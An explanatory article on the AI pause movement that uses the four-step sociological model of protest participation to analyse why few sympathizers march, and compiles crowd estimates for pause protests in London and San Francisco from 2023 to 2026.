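# From Concern to Protest: Where the AI Pause Movement Loses Its Potential Supporters

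## What is the funnel from worry about AI to protest?

The AI pause movement is a loose set of campaign groups that want a halt, usually binding and international, to the development of the most advanced AI systems. Far more people share its worry than attend its protests. In an October survey by The Associated Press and the research center NORC, 64% of Americans said AI is developing "too fast", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). On November 14, about 150 people gathered outside the San Francisco headquarters of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to demand a treaty between the United States and China, according to the Greek news site Enikos in *«Stop The AI Race»*.

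Most of the gap between those two numbers has fairly ordinary causes. Some people think AI is moving too fast but don't want a halt. Others want a halt but never hear about the march, don't see the point of it, or plan to go and then have to work that day. Sociologists break protest participation into steps like these, as two Dutch researchers did for a peace demonstration in the 1980s, and usually picture the result as a funnel.

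A funnel here means a sequence of groups, each part of the one before. It starts with the whole population. Some of these people are sympathizers, who agree with the movement's aim whether or not they have acted on it. Together they make up the movement's mobilization potential, everyone it could in principle draw on. Some sympathizers then receive a mobilization attempt, which is any message or personal request that tells them about an action and invites them to take part, such as a leaflet outside a station or a text from a friend. Some of the people invited want to go, and some of those who want to go get past the barriers, which are practical obstacles such as a work shift, a long journey or an illness. The conversion rate is the share of people at one step who reach the next.

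In a hypothetical town of 100,000 people, a local group calls a march for an AI pause. Half the residents agree with the aim. The organizers and their friends invite two in five of these supporters. One in five of the people invited decides to go, and half of those attend.

| Group | Conversion rate from the group before | People |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | | 100,000 |
| Sympathizers | 50% | 50,000 |
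| Sympathizers with an invitation | 40% | 20,000 |
| Invited people who want to go | 20% | 4,000 |
| Marchers | 50% | 2,000 |

The losses at each step multiply, so although no single one looks disastrous, 96 of every 100 sympathizers do not march. The number of people who agree is therefore 25 times the 2,000 who march.

The town's turnout is also much higher than in reality. San Francisco has roughly 800,000 residents, so at the town's rates about 16,000 people would have stood outside OpenAI in November. The real conversion rates must be far lower at one or more steps, but we can't tell which from the size of the crowd. A second town with the same 50,000 sympathizers could also get 2,000 marchers by inviting only one in five of them, if two in five of those invited wanted to go and half of those made it. The second town could double its march by inviting as many people as the first town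 does. The first town has already told 20,000 sympathizers about the march, and 16,000 of them weren't interested, so its organizers would probably do better to find out why than to invite more people.

The arithmetic leaves out an important complication. Activists tend to invite people they know, who are probably keener than the average sympathizer, so inviting people more widely may well lower the conversion rate at the next step. People also skip steps. For example, someone can go to a march with a friend and become convinced there.

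### Winning agreement and getting people out

Sociologists distinguish two jobs that organizers do along the funnel. Consensus mobilization is winning agreement with a cause, and action mobilization is getting people who already agree to take part in a particular action. In the town, consensus mobilization produces the 50,000 sympathizers, and the rows below them in the table depend on action mobilization.

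Organizers can use the distinction to decide where to put their effort. If few people agree with a pause, organizers need to persuade more of them through talks, films, articles and advertising, and a better sign-up page for the march will do little. If plenty of people already agree, another advertising campaign mostly adds to the number of sympathizers who stay home. Within action mobilization, the remedy depends on what keeps a sympathizer from marching. Someone who never heard about the march needs an invitation, someone who thinks marching is useless needs a reason to think it could work, and someone who can't afford the train needs a seat on a coach.

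Campaign groups working on AI divide the work of raising concern and turning it into action, partly on purpose. ControlAI, founded in 2023, runs advertising campaigns and lobbies lawmakers but organizes no demonstrations, according to *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* in Transformer, a newsletter about AI. The British protest group PauseAI UK, directed by Joseph Miller, focuses on action. *One Year of PauseAI UK* (2026), the group's account of its work, assumes that people differ in how much evidence they need before superhuman AI worries them, and that these differences follow a bell curve. As AI improves, more people become worried. On this view, much of the persuading happens through AI progress itself and other organizations already spend heavily on mass communication, so PauseAI UK should concentrate on turning existing concern into action.

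Its methods fit the funnel quite closely. The group finds it easier to get sign-ups for a conference than for a protest, so it holds the two around the same time and steers conference guests toward the march. Its local branches invite people by advertising protests, and they remove a barrier by helping to arrange transport. They also give a standard talk on AI risk, so the group still does some consensus mobilization.

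This is a bet that enough people already agree, and agree with a halt in particular. Da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, are less sure that people will come to agree without a deliberate effort to persuade them. Matilda da Rui is Miller's deputy, and Maxime Fournes heads the international body to which PauseAI UK belongs. They count most of the general population as oblivious to catastrophic risk from AI, which makes awareness the bottleneck. But they also describe people who think citizens can do nothing about it. Such people may sympathize with the movement but drop out at the third step, wanting to go. Another warning about the dangers of AI could easily have no effect on them, or make them more fatalistic. Da Rui and Fournes think these people need to see that they can do something useful, and need organizers to make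 doing it easier.

### The groups that call the protests

PauseAI is the best-known name and covers several organizations. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded it in 2023. PauseAI Global, with Fournes as chief executive, coordinates a federation of national chapters and gives new ones their first funding. One of those chapters, PauseAI UK, runs on about £100,000 a year and has organized or co-organized the largest marches in London. PauseAI US is separate from the federation, has its own leadership, and works with the federation's chapters only informally. In late 2025, Transformer listed its leader as Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist.

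Pull the Plug is a newer British group that campaigns against the harms of AI products already in use. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* (2026) reports that its founders are Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. The founders want citizens' assemblies with legal force to decide how AI develops. The group had about 300 members by October 2026, according to a Guardian figure cited by the Croatian site srednja.hr in *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*. Its members interrupt industry events, a tactic that Fournes considers counterproductive.

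Stop the AI Race is Michaël Trazzi's group. Trazzi, a former AI researcher, went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025 and has since led marches past the AI companies' offices in San Francisco. Stop AI is a separate, more confrontational group whose members have blocked OpenAI's doors.

### What a pause would stop

The groups use "pause" to mean something narrower than switching AI off. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices* describes a proposal from Trazzi's group under which people could keep using existing systems while companies stopped training larger and more capable ones. Researchers would move to narrower applications of AI and to alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend.

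The demand is usually conditional as well, because each company and country fears that the others would carry on. A former software engineer protesting in San Francisco in November said that if only the AI company Anthropic slows down, OpenAI pulls ahead, and if only the United States slows down, China does. Stop AI Race has therefore asked the head of every major AI company to promise a pause if every other major company credibly does the same, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). For the London march of February 2026, PauseAI asked company heads for a similar statement of support in principle, with independent auditors to check that companies and countries kept to a treaty.

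PauseAI wants its campaign to end in a treaty. *One Year of PauseAI UK* describes an international agency that would decide when developers could safely build more powerful systems, and argues that governments could enforce its decisions because the supply chain for AI chips is centralized. Da Rui and Fournes describe the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe, and say they would back a better one if it turned up. They chose a pause partly because a movement "needs one clear, defensible demand".

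A person who tells a pollster that AI is developing too fast doesn't necessarily think governments should stop companies from training larger models. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September survey in which Americans on the whole wanted AI development to slow down and very few wanted it to stop completely. A pause, meaning a temporary, conditional halt to one kind of development, falls between these two positions, so the number of sympathizers at the top of the funnel is probably smaller than the number of people who want a slower pace and larger than the number who want a complete stop.

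### Extinction and the other grievances

PauseAI's central worry is that companies will build AI systems more capable than any human and lose control of them, and that everyone will die as a result. At a London march in November 2026, a protester identified only as Chris in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* called this an extra risk from the most dangerous systems, separate from concerns such as cyber security. This worry differs from most political grievances in that nobody has suffered the harm yet. The case for acting depends on a forecast, much of it about systems that don't exist.

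Many people on the same marches came for other reasons. Transformer reported that the February march included picture-book illustrators who objected that AI companies copy their work and replace them, and a musician who wanted licenses for legitimate uses of AI. Marchers also often raised data centers and their water use. In San Francisco in July, marchers also complained about rents and job cuts. When Miller handed out leaflets outside a London underground station in the autumn, the people who stopped talked to him about cognitive decline in schools and sloppy work in offices, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. Younger people talked more about AI "killing everyone". The article carries the same reporting that srednja.hr credits to the Guardian.

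These grievances can call for different remedies. A pause on training larger models would leave today's image generators running, so it would do little for an illustrator losing commissions to them now. It would do more for someone who fears the next generation of systems will take their job, and it might help people fighting a new data center if companies then needed fewer of them. PauseAI UK treats the nearer worries as important in their own right and as "a good stepping stone" to the extinction argument. That may be right, but I know of no reason to assume that most people take the next step, and someone who sympathizes with Pull the Plug's cause doesn't necessarily sympathize with a pause.

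The mixture of causes makes it harder to count how many people marched for any one of them. PauseAI UK says that it and Pull the Plug had equal numbers among the roughly 300 marchers in February. A reader commenting under *One Year of PauseAI UK* concluded that only about 150 of them were there to ask for a pause. That correction is useful but rough, because people who signed up through Pull the Plug may also want a pause. Comparing marchers with sympathizers is valid only if both are counted for the same cause.

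### What a crowd count can show

A protest count gives a rough minimum for how many people cared enough to give up several hours on that day and in that place. It is rough because counts of the same event can differ widely. Estimates in news reports of the July march in San Francisco ranged from just over 200 people to about 400.

Politicians have reason to care about that minimum, because they can barely see sympathizers who never write, call or march. Da Rui and Fournes take from the historical sociologist Charles Tilly the idea that movements impress political leaders through worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment, and they use protests to show the size and seriousness of their support. They report that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them at their Brussels conference in February and asked for more public support.

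A count of marchers is a very poor measure of public opinion, though. It doesn't distinguish among the people who stay home, who include opponents, the indifferent, sympathizers who weren't invited, and sympathizers who had to care for a sick child. A big march also doesn't prove that most people agree, because a well-organized minority can fill a square.

Turnout counts are more informative when the same group marches in the same city several times, but even then growth can have more than one cause. PauseAI's London protest in summer 2025 drew a few dozen people, according to Transformer, and the February march drew around 300 at its peak. Public worry may have grown in between, but Pull the Plug had also joined as an organizer, with its own supporters and sign-up page, so some of the increase probably came from more people being invited.

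## How does the four-step model of protest participation work?

Klandermans and Oegema (1987) developed the four-step model in *Potentials, Networks, Motivations, and Barriers* to explain why most people who opposed nuclear missiles stayed away from a demonstration against them. They studied the Dutch peace movement's campaign against a plan to place 48 cruise missiles at a military base in Woensdrecht. In 1983, 550,000 people protested against the plan in The Hague, according to *Kruisraketten Ongewenst* ("cruise missiles unwanted"), a Dutch university thesis.

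Even so, about 95 of every 100 opponents of the missiles stayed home. In the survey by Klandermans and Oegema, 74% of respondents opposed the missiles and 4% took part in the demonstration, according to *Micromobilization*, a textbook chapter on how people become involved in social movements. The 4% looks plausible, because 550,000 people were just under 4% of the Dutch population of a little over 14 million. The agreement may be partly luck, as crowd estimates are rough and 4% of a survey is a small number of people, only 20 in a survey of 500.

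Researchers already had several explanations for why some people protest and others don't. One old tradition, which David Snow and Pamela Oliver describe in their chapter of *Sociological Perspectives on Social Psychology* (Cook, Fine and House, eds., 1995), held that crowds sweep up isolated, easily influenced people. By the 1970s most scholars had turned to organization, money and social networks, and treated grievances as nearly universal. The economist Mancur Olson had argued in 1965 that a rational person leaves protest to others, because he benefits anyway if it succeeds. Klandermans (2015), in *Collective Action*, objects that Olson's argument explains why people stay home but does poorly at explaining why anyone goes.

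Klandermans and Oegema assigned these explanations to different steps of the funnel: sympathizing, being invited, wanting to go and getting past the barriers. They separated the steps because, they argued, each needs its own theory and requires organizers to do a different job. *Mesomobilization Contexts*, Gerhards and Rucht's study of two West German protest campaigns, traces the size of the mobilization potential to broad social factors such as demography and ideology. These factors explain little about why one sympathizer had to work on the day of the march and another didn't.

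According to *Micromobilization*, to join the demonstration, a Dutch opponent of the missiles needed contact with the peace movement, acquaintances who intended to go, and a day free of obstacles such as illness or work. The opponent also had to believe that the demonstration would have some effect, but it was enough to think it would push the Dutch government to do something about the nuclear arms race, even if it did not stop the missiles.

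To measure these steps, researchers need to find people who didn't go to a protest as well as people who did, and preferably interview both groups before and after it. Someone who missed a march can easily decide afterwards that they never meant to go, so a survey taken only afterwards probably mixes up people who didn't want to go with people who couldn't. Researchers rarely compare participants with nonparticipants, and Van Laer (2017), in *The Mobilization Dropout Race*, attributes this to the difficulty of organizing interviews before and after a protest.

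### Splitting the loss between the steps

The share of a population that turns out equals the product of the conversion rates at the four steps:

turnout share = sympathy rate × invitation rate × willingness rate × attendance rate

The model multiplies the share of people who agree with the cause by the share of those who receive a mobilization attempt, the share of those who then want to go, and the share of those who get past the barriers. In the hypothetical town from the previous section, these rates multiply to 2%.

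Counting the people who drop out at each step exaggerates the importance of the early steps, because more people are still there to lose. In the town, 50,000 people drop out for lack of sympathy and only 2,000 because of practical barriers. But each of these steps halves the remaining group, so eliminating the losses at either one would double the size of the march.

A fairer measure uses logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The logarithms of the four rates add up to the logarithm of the turnout share, so each step has a definite part of the total:

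a step's share of the loss = log(rate at that step) ÷ log(turnout share)

The shares add up to 100% and are the same for any base of logarithm. For willingness in the town, the natural logarithm of 0.20 is −1.61 and that of 0.02 is −3.91, so willingness accounts for 1.61/3.91, or 41%, of the loss.

| Step in the town | Conversion rate | People lost | Share of the loss | Marchers if the rate were 100% |
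|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | 50% | 50,000 | 18% | 4,000 |
| Invitation | 40% | 30,000 | 23% | 5,000 |
| Willingness | 20% | 16,000 | 41% | 10,000 |
| Attendance | 50% | 2,000 | 18% | 4,000 |

For the Dutch demonstration, the sympathy rate is 0.74 and the turnout share is 0.04. Their natural logarithms are −0.30 and −3.22, so lack of sympathy accounts for about 9% of the loss on a logarithmic scale. Invitation, willingness and attendance account for the other 91%, so at least one of them must account for 30% or more, over three times as much as sympathy. The largest loss therefore came after people already agreed with the cause, in the stage the previous section calls action mobilization.

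We can't work out from the 74% and the 4% alone which of the three later steps lost the largest share of the people who reached it. We would also need the share of people left after invitation and after willingness. The three later rates multiply to 0.054 (4 divided by 74), so if those rates had been equal, each step would have kept about 38% of the people who reached it.

Opposing the missiles isn't the same as sympathizing with the peace movement, since *Micromobilization* points out that people also have to approve of a movement's methods. For example, the environmental group Earth First! sponsored driving large nails into trees to deter loggers, which plenty of people who oppose logging reject. A peaceful demonstration probably put off far fewer people, and the conclusion would hold even if the estimate of sympathizers were far off. Sympathy could be the largest loss of the four steps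 only if it accounted for at least a quarter of the total loss. With a turnout of 4%, that would require fewer than 45% of the population to sympathize.

### Equal gains and unequal room

Because the rates multiply, raising any one of them by a given percentage raises turnout by the same percentage. If the organizers in the town raise the invitation rate by a tenth, from 40% to 44%, they get 2,200 marchers instead of 2,000. Raising willingness from 20% to 22%, or attendance from 50% to 55%, has the same effect.

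A gain of one percentage point adds more marchers at a step where the rate is low. Raising willingness from 20% to 21% brings 5% more marchers, while raising attendance from 50% to 51% brings only 2% more.

The steps also differ in how far they can improve, because no rate can go above 100%. The last column of the table gives the limits. If every resident of the town sympathized, the march would only double, but if every invited sympathizer wanted to go, it would be five times as large. Each step's share of the loss measures this room for improvement on a logarithmic scale.

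The Dutch peace movement had little left to gain from persuasion. If it had won over the whole population, and the converts had been as likely to march as existing supporters, turnout in The Hague would have risen from 4% to 5.4%, or from 550,000 people to roughly 740,000. That assumption about converts is generous, since the last people to be persuaded are probably less keen. If every existing supporter had completed the three later steps, turnout would have been more than 18 times higher. No movement comes close to that, but even doubling the rate at one of those steps would have added another 550,000 people.

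A step with a lot of room for improvement can still take a lot of effort to improve. It may have that room because nobody knows how to improve it. The town's organizers might find that six months of talks raise willingness from 20% to 22%, while a weekend of phone calls raises the invitation rate from 40% to 50%. In that case they should make the phone calls, even though willingness accounts for more of the loss.

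In real campaigns the rates also affect one another. Klandermans notes that people who expect a small crowd have little reason to join it, so the expectation tends to come true. Inviting many more people could therefore raise willingness, if those invited conclude that the march will be large. It could also lower willingness, if organizers run out of enthusiastic friends and start inviting less interested strangers. The formula assumes that the other rates stay the same when one changes, so it gives a reasonable first estimate only for small changes.

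### A worked case from Three Mile Island

A study of an American protest organization makes it possible to separate the losses at each step after sympathy. In March 1979, an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania led more than 150,000 residents to leave their homes temporarily. Local people then formed an organization to keep the plant shut and monitor the cleanup. Only 13% of the residents who agreed with these goals took part in its activities. Walsh and Warland (1983), whose results *Micromobilization* reproduces, asked the other 87% why they had not.

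These reasons fit the steps fairly well. Not knowing that the organization existed (26%) and never receiving an invitation (8%) belong to the invitation step. Another 33% gave reasons that amount to not wanting to take part, such as a dislike of joining groups, disagreement with the tactics, a feeling of powerlessness, or the belief that others could do the job. Family and personal preoccupations (18%) and economic pressures (7%) look like barriers. The remaining 8% gave other reasons, which the calculation below divides proportionally among the three steps.

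| Step | Sympathizers left, of 100 | Conversion rate | Share of the loss after sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation | 68 | 68% | 19% |
| Willingness | 37 | 54% | 30% |
| Attendance | 13 | 35% | 51% |

The barriers step loses the largest share of the people who reach it, although fewer people named a barrier than gave either of the other kinds of reason. After the two earlier steps, 37 people remained, and about two thirds of them named a barrier.

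This result depends heavily on what "family and personal preoccupations" means. For some residents it presumably meant a sick parent or three small children, but for others it may have been a polite way to say that they cared more about other things. If all 18% belong under willingness instead, willingness accounts for 61% of the loss and attendance for only 20%. Reclassifying this one answer could therefore reverse the finding, so any claim about which step loses the most people depends on how well the survey question separates "couldn't" from "didn't want to".

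Another complication is that each resident's answer counts under only one reason. Someone who had never heard of the organization may also have had no free evenings, in which case an invitation would have moved the loss from the invitation step to the attendance step without adding a participant. More generally, fixing an early step brings in fewer people than the formula predicts if the newly invited have more obstacles or less interest than the people organizers had already reached.

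Residents in this case could take part in an organization's activities over a long period, whereas Dutch opponents of the missiles had to be in The Hague on a particular day. The rates from this case are therefore a poor guide to a single march, but the exercise shows what inputs the model needs.

### One place at a high point

The evidence of Klandermans and Oegema has two obvious limits. Their sample was local, and it came from a movement at its peak.

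People in different places hear about protests in different ways. Hanspeter Kriesi, whose research on the same Dutch campaign is summarized in *Micromobilization*, found that where local peace organizations were weak, participants more often came through countercultural networks, meaning left-wing neighborhoods and their social circles. Where the counterculture was weak, participants more often came through local organizations. Snow and Oliver report that Kriesi found contact with the movement hard to avoid in the left-wing neighborhoods because the movement was part of everyday life. A survey might find that nearly everybody there knew about the march but few people in a quiet commuter town did. The two places could then lose the most potential participants at different steps.

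The Dutch peace movement's largest demonstration drew 4% of the country, which is about as large as demonstrations get. Klandermans writes that even mass mobilization rarely involves more than a few percent of the population. Between 2002 and 2010, a fairly steady 6–7% of people in 16 European countries told the European Social Survey that they had joined a lawful demonstration for any cause in the past year. The Dutch movement drew more than half that share for a single cause on a single occasion. The rates at which its sympathizers completed the later steps are therefore probably close to the best a movement can hope for, and a young movement such as the one for an AI pause should expect lower rates.

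It is harder to say which steps would account for the difference. A small movement has fewer members to invite people, so its invitation rate is probably much lower. Its sympathizers also know fewer people who are going, which likely makes them less willing to go. Barriers such as illness and work shifts presumably vary less between movements, though a march in a distant capital is harder to reach than one in a small country like the Netherlands.

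There is some evidence that the general approach works outside the Dutch case. Van Laer studied 2,100 potential and actual participants in a national climate demonstration in Belgium, treating mobilization as a process with several stages. He found that personal networks and motives played distinct roles at different stages, as one would expect if the steps have different causes.

The steps can share a cause, though. *Soc 924* (2014), Pamela Oliver's annotated reading list for her students, says that in the Dutch study network ties were the strongest predictor both of hearing about the demonstration and of deciding to go. Klandermans and Oegema's claim that each step needs its own theory therefore looks a little too strong. An invitation from a friend can also be more effective than a leaflet, even if each counts as one mobilization attempt.

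### People who skip steps or take them in another order

In the model, a person agrees with the cause, then hears about the march, then decides to go. Several studies have found activists who did not follow this sequence.

Some people join a movement without being invited. *Micromobilization* describes interviews with 34 women in a movement. Eight became involved on their own initiative, while friends or acquaintances recruited 13, husbands or boyfriends 3, and other family members 10. The chapter also summarizes sociologist Kristin Luker's study of both sides of the US abortion conflict. Other people had recruited most of the pro-choice activists, while pro-life activists were more likely to have sought out their movement themselves.

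The formula multiplies by the invitation rate, so it leaves out people who come without being invited. They can be added as a separate group. If 200 of the town's marchers came uninvited, the four rates account for the other 1,800, and the 200 are added to that. Alternatively, anyone who hears about the march in any way can be counted as invited. The formula then covers everyone, since nobody can attend a march without learning of it, but organizers can't tell how much of the invitation rate is due to their own work. Klandermans and Oegema described this step as becoming the target of a mobilization attempt, while Oliver's summary of their model describes it as learning about the protest. Anyone comparing invitation rates from two surveys needs to check which of the two each survey asked about.

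The order of the steps is a more serious problem. Munson's study of pro-life activists (2008) found that many of them joined before they held firm beliefs about abortion. Many of the 34 women in *Micromobilization* said they got involved because their convictions had changed, but for most of them the change came after they had met people in the movement. Someone who asked these women only why they joined, and not when they came to believe, would have got the order wrong.

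Luker found that pro-life activists cared so much that they went looking for the movement, whereas Munson found that many hardly had a view until they were in it. One possible explanation for the difference is that a new movement has few members who could invite anyone, so its first activists have to be people with strong convictions. Once the movement has grown, its members can bring in friends with weaker views. If so, the four steps in their usual order describe a movement's early activists better than its later ones.

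Defenders of the model reply that the steps are analytic, meaning that they separate the conditions for taking part without saying when a person meets each one. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a woman joined a march because she opposed abortion or came to oppose it because a friend took her along to meetings. On the day of the march, she sympathized with the cause, had been asked to go, wanted to go, and faced no barrier. Published descriptions of the model give this reply some support. Klandermans and Oegema justified separating the steps because each requires different theories and different work, and neither reason depends on a fixed order. Walgrave and Klandermans (2010) later described informing people, motivating them and helping them past barriers as three "aspects" of one process. But the 1987 paper calls them steps and presents them as a sequence in which a person "becomes"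 each thing in turn.

The reply works for the product formula. A survey taken just before a march can sort people by the four conditions, however they came to meet them, and the product of the rates will equal the turnout. But under this reply, the share of the loss at each step depends on the order in which the researcher counts the conditions. Suppose the organizers in the town also invite 2,000 residents who don't agree with them. If the researcher counts sympathy first, 50% of residents sympathize and 40% of those have an invitation. If the researcher counts invitations first, 22% of residents have one and 91% of those sympathize. Either way, there are 20,000 invited sympathizers, but lack of sympathy accounts for 43% of the loss up to that point in the first count and 6% in the second.

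The usual order, with sympathy first, is still a sensible convention. It matches the way most organizers think, and polls on sympathy are much easier to find than surveys on invitations. Comparisons between movements are fair as long as the researcher uses the same order for each. But the convention can't be used to predict what would happen if organizers changed one of the rates, because that depends on how people come to meet the conditions.

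If some people become convinced after they join in, as Munson found, organizers can also gain marchers by inviting people who are undecided. An organizer who followed the four-step model literally would invite only sympathizers. In the town, if organizers invited 10,000 of the 50,000 residents who don't sympathize and 2% of them came along with a friend, the march would grow by 200 people, or a tenth. Each of these invitations would yield a fifth as many marchers as one to a sympathizer, since 10% of invited sympathizers march. Inviting non-sympathizers might still be worthwhile for a movement that has already invited most of its sympathizers.

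People can also move backward through the steps. Klandermans notes that people may lose their sympathy during a campaign, and he and Oegema later studied a Dutch petition in which some people who had meant to sign changed their minds. The conversion rates therefore describe only the time when they were measured. Accurate surveys of the same town two months before a march and the day before it can give different sympathy and willingness rates.

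## How many people have turned out for AI pause protests?

No head count of an AI pause protest seems to exist, although most of the crowds were small enough for one person to count. The available figures are estimates by organizers, reporters and marchers. They put the two largest protests, both in London, at about 300 people in February 2026 and between 300 and 1,000 in November.

### From two or three people to a few dozen

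In May 2023, two or three people protested outside a London talk by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, according to MIT Technology Review, as quoted in Future Humanism's *500 People Marched Against AI in London* (2026). That October, PauseAI called protests in seven cities on the same day. Campaign for AI Safety (2023) then advertised another for November 1 at Bletchley Park, the English estate where governments were meeting to discuss AI safety. PauseAI UK later published a chart of its turnouts, from which a commenter read a figure of about 20 for that November.

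About 20 people protested outside the British science and technology ministry in May 2024, according to ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024). PauseAI said that 14 cities in 12 countries were taking part. If every city had matched London, the total would have been about 280, fewer than marched in London alone in February 2026. The real total was probably lower, since Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK says that London has consistently drawn the biggest crowds.

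In June 2025, PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* reports that the group complained that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without honoring earlier commitments. Transformer put the crowd at a few dozen, and a commenter put it at about 75. PauseAI had brought around 60 volunteers from around the world to London that month for a training conference, so much of the crowd may have been visitors.

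### London in February 2026

Estimates of attendance at the London march on February 28, 2026 range from a couple of hundred people (MIT Technology Review) to "thousands". PauseAI (2026) announced the same day that more than 300 people had marched, and Pull the Plug, which co-organized the march, said 500.

PauseAI's and Pull the Plug's figures can both be right because they measure different things. Transformer reports a peak of 300 people at one time and a total of 500 over the whole day, including the discussion assembly after the march. Future Humanism's headline mistakenly gave 500 as the number of marchers.

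Total attendance is in principle the better figure for calculating conversion rates, since someone who stayed for an hour still completed all four steps. But Miller says PauseAI UK's figures generally record the largest number present at once, so peak attendance is more useful here for comparisons over time.

A moving crowd is also hard to count. Miller said he could not see everyone from any one spot at the February march, and he called his own figure of 300 highly uncertain. The usual way to estimate a stationary crowd is to multiply the area it fills by the number of people per square meter. A rally that covers 150 square meters holds 150 people at one per square meter and 300 at two, so a small error in judging how tightly people are standing can double the estimate. For a march, it is better to count people as they pass a narrow point, although this misses anyone who joins later or has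 already left.

Organizers have an incentive to pick the larger of two plausible numbers, and news outlets sometimes repeat it. Nine months after the February march, the Turkish broadcaster A News and the newspaper Yeni Şafak both wrote that "more than 300 people" had taken part and described the route in almost the same words as PauseAI's press release. Their reports therefore add no evidence for PauseAI's count.

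Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), written by a volunteer who took part, gives the highest estimate, putting the crowd in the thousands. No other estimate comes close. *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, written by a marcher who disliked the event and objected to the speakers' "doomer" rhetoric, reports "a few hundred people". This is a more useful check because the marcher had little reason to flatter the organizers. A peak of about 300, give or take a hundred, therefore looks right.

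The 300 includes that marcher too, so the size of a joint march doesn't show how many people supported a pause. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* is by another of the 300, who came because of the risk of extinction and would regret having added to the numbers if journalists presented the march as a protest against billionaire tech bosses. Miller thought the commenter's figure of 150 pause supporters was a bit low, since many people were there for both groups and PauseAI had more sign-ups than Pull the Plug. Around 200 pause supporters is a fair guess.

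### San Francisco in 2026

Some of the disagreement over turnout in San Francisco probably comes from when people counted. On March 21, the march organized by Michaël Trazzi's group, Stop the AI Race, began outside Anthropic. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026), a local television report, describes "dozens" of people there. Trazzi posted that nearly 200 people had marched, according to Financial Express. One of the speakers, in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, mentions about 50 people who went on to a park afterwards and about 100 other marchers, roughly 150 in total. A television crew that filmed only the start would have missed latecomers, so the higher figures are more believable.

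The same speaker thought most of the San Francisco marchers expected AI to go rogue and kill everyone. If so, nearly all of them wanted a pause, and the march had almost as many pause supporters as the much larger one in London three weeks earlier.

The next march, on July 11, was larger. The San Francisco Chronicle reported more than 200 people, according to Hindustan Times, and Financial Express reported about 400 without naming a source. *Photos* (Hunter, 2026), published on a local news site, put the turnout at "hundreds". The writer Robin Sloan, who marched that day, estimated the "low hundreds" in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026). Most of these reports are consistent with a turnout of 200 to 300.

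Sloan came because this march made a single specific demand, and would not have joined one against AI in general. That is some reason to think that pause supporters made up a larger share of the San Francisco crowds than of the London one, although marchers in July also had other complaints.

On Thursday, September 17, Stop the AI Race protested beside Dreamforce, a technology conference with around 43,000 visitors. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reported about two dozen people in the morning, and *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (Africanews, 2026) reported "dozens" on the march that followed. The group's two earlier marches were on Saturdays, so the low turnout may only mean that people were at work. It is still striking because PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups had just jumped after a run of alarming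 news about AI. PauseAI also protested in London, Paris and Berlin that month, but there seem to be no reliable crowd figures for those protests.

### London in November 2026

On Saturday, November 21, PauseAI UK led a march from near the BBC's offices to the prime minister's residence in Downing Street. A News and Yeni Şafak reported "hundreds" of people. Yeni Şafak's interviews with marchers came from Anadolu, the Turkish state news agency. A correspondent for TASS, the Russian state news agency, put the crowd at about 1,000, according to the Moscow-region news site Подмосковье сегодня (*«Поставьте ИИ на паузу». У резиденции премьера Британии прошел митинг против ИИ*, "Put AI on pause").

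These reports conflict less than they seem to. A reporter could describe 800 people as "hundreds" or as about a thousand. TASS also described the crowd at Downing Street, where the march ended, and people may have joined along the way. But each figure is one reporter's impression, and neither the police nor the organizers seem to have published a count. The reports support only a range of 300 to 1,000 people.

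The table of estimates leaves out an autumn rally of hundreds of people outside the London office of Palantir, a data company, because the rally was not a protest for a pause. It also leaves out Pull the Plug's December 5 march because there seems to be no published count.

| Date and place | Estimates and who made them | Plausible crowd |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023, London | 2 or 3 (MIT Technology Review, in Future Humanism) | 2–3 |
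| November 2023, Britain | about 20 (commenter, from PauseAI UK's chart) | 20 |
| May 13, 2024, London | about 20 (ReadWrite) | 20 |
| June 2025, London | a few dozen (Transformer); about 75 (commenter) | 40–75 |
| February 28, 2026, London | more than 300 (PauseAI); 300 at the peak (Transformer); 500 over the day (Pull the Plug); a couple of hundred (MIT Technology Review); a few hundred (*Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*); thousands (Extinction Rebellion UK) | 200–400 at the peak |
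| March 21, 2026, San Francisco | dozens at the start (Campbell); about 150 (*Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*); nearly 200 (Trazzi) | 150–200 |
| July 11, 2026, San Francisco | more than 200 (San Francisco Chronicle); hundreds (Hunter); low hundreds (Sloan); about 400 (Financial Express) | 200–400 |
| September 17, 2026, San Francisco | about two dozen in the morning (Torrez); dozens (Africanews) | 25–100 |
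| November 14, 2026, San Francisco | about 150 (Enikos) | 150 |
| November 21, 2026, London | hundreds (A News, Yeni Şafak); about 1,000 (TASS, in Подмосковье сегодня) | 300–1,000 |

### Does attendance double every seven months?

In spring 2026, PauseAI UK said that attendance at its protests had been doubling about every seven months. The time it takes a crowd to double follows from any two counts:

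doubling time = months between the protests ÷ log₂(later count ÷ earlier count)

Attendance grew from 20 people at the November 2023 protest to 300 at the one in February 2026. That is 3.9 doublings in 28 months, or one every 7.1 months on average, so the claim matches the group's own numbers.

The doubling time depends a lot on which protests one includes. If the series starts in May 2024, when the crowd was also about 20, it falls to 5.5 months. If the series starts with the two or three people outside Altman's talk, it falls to about five months.

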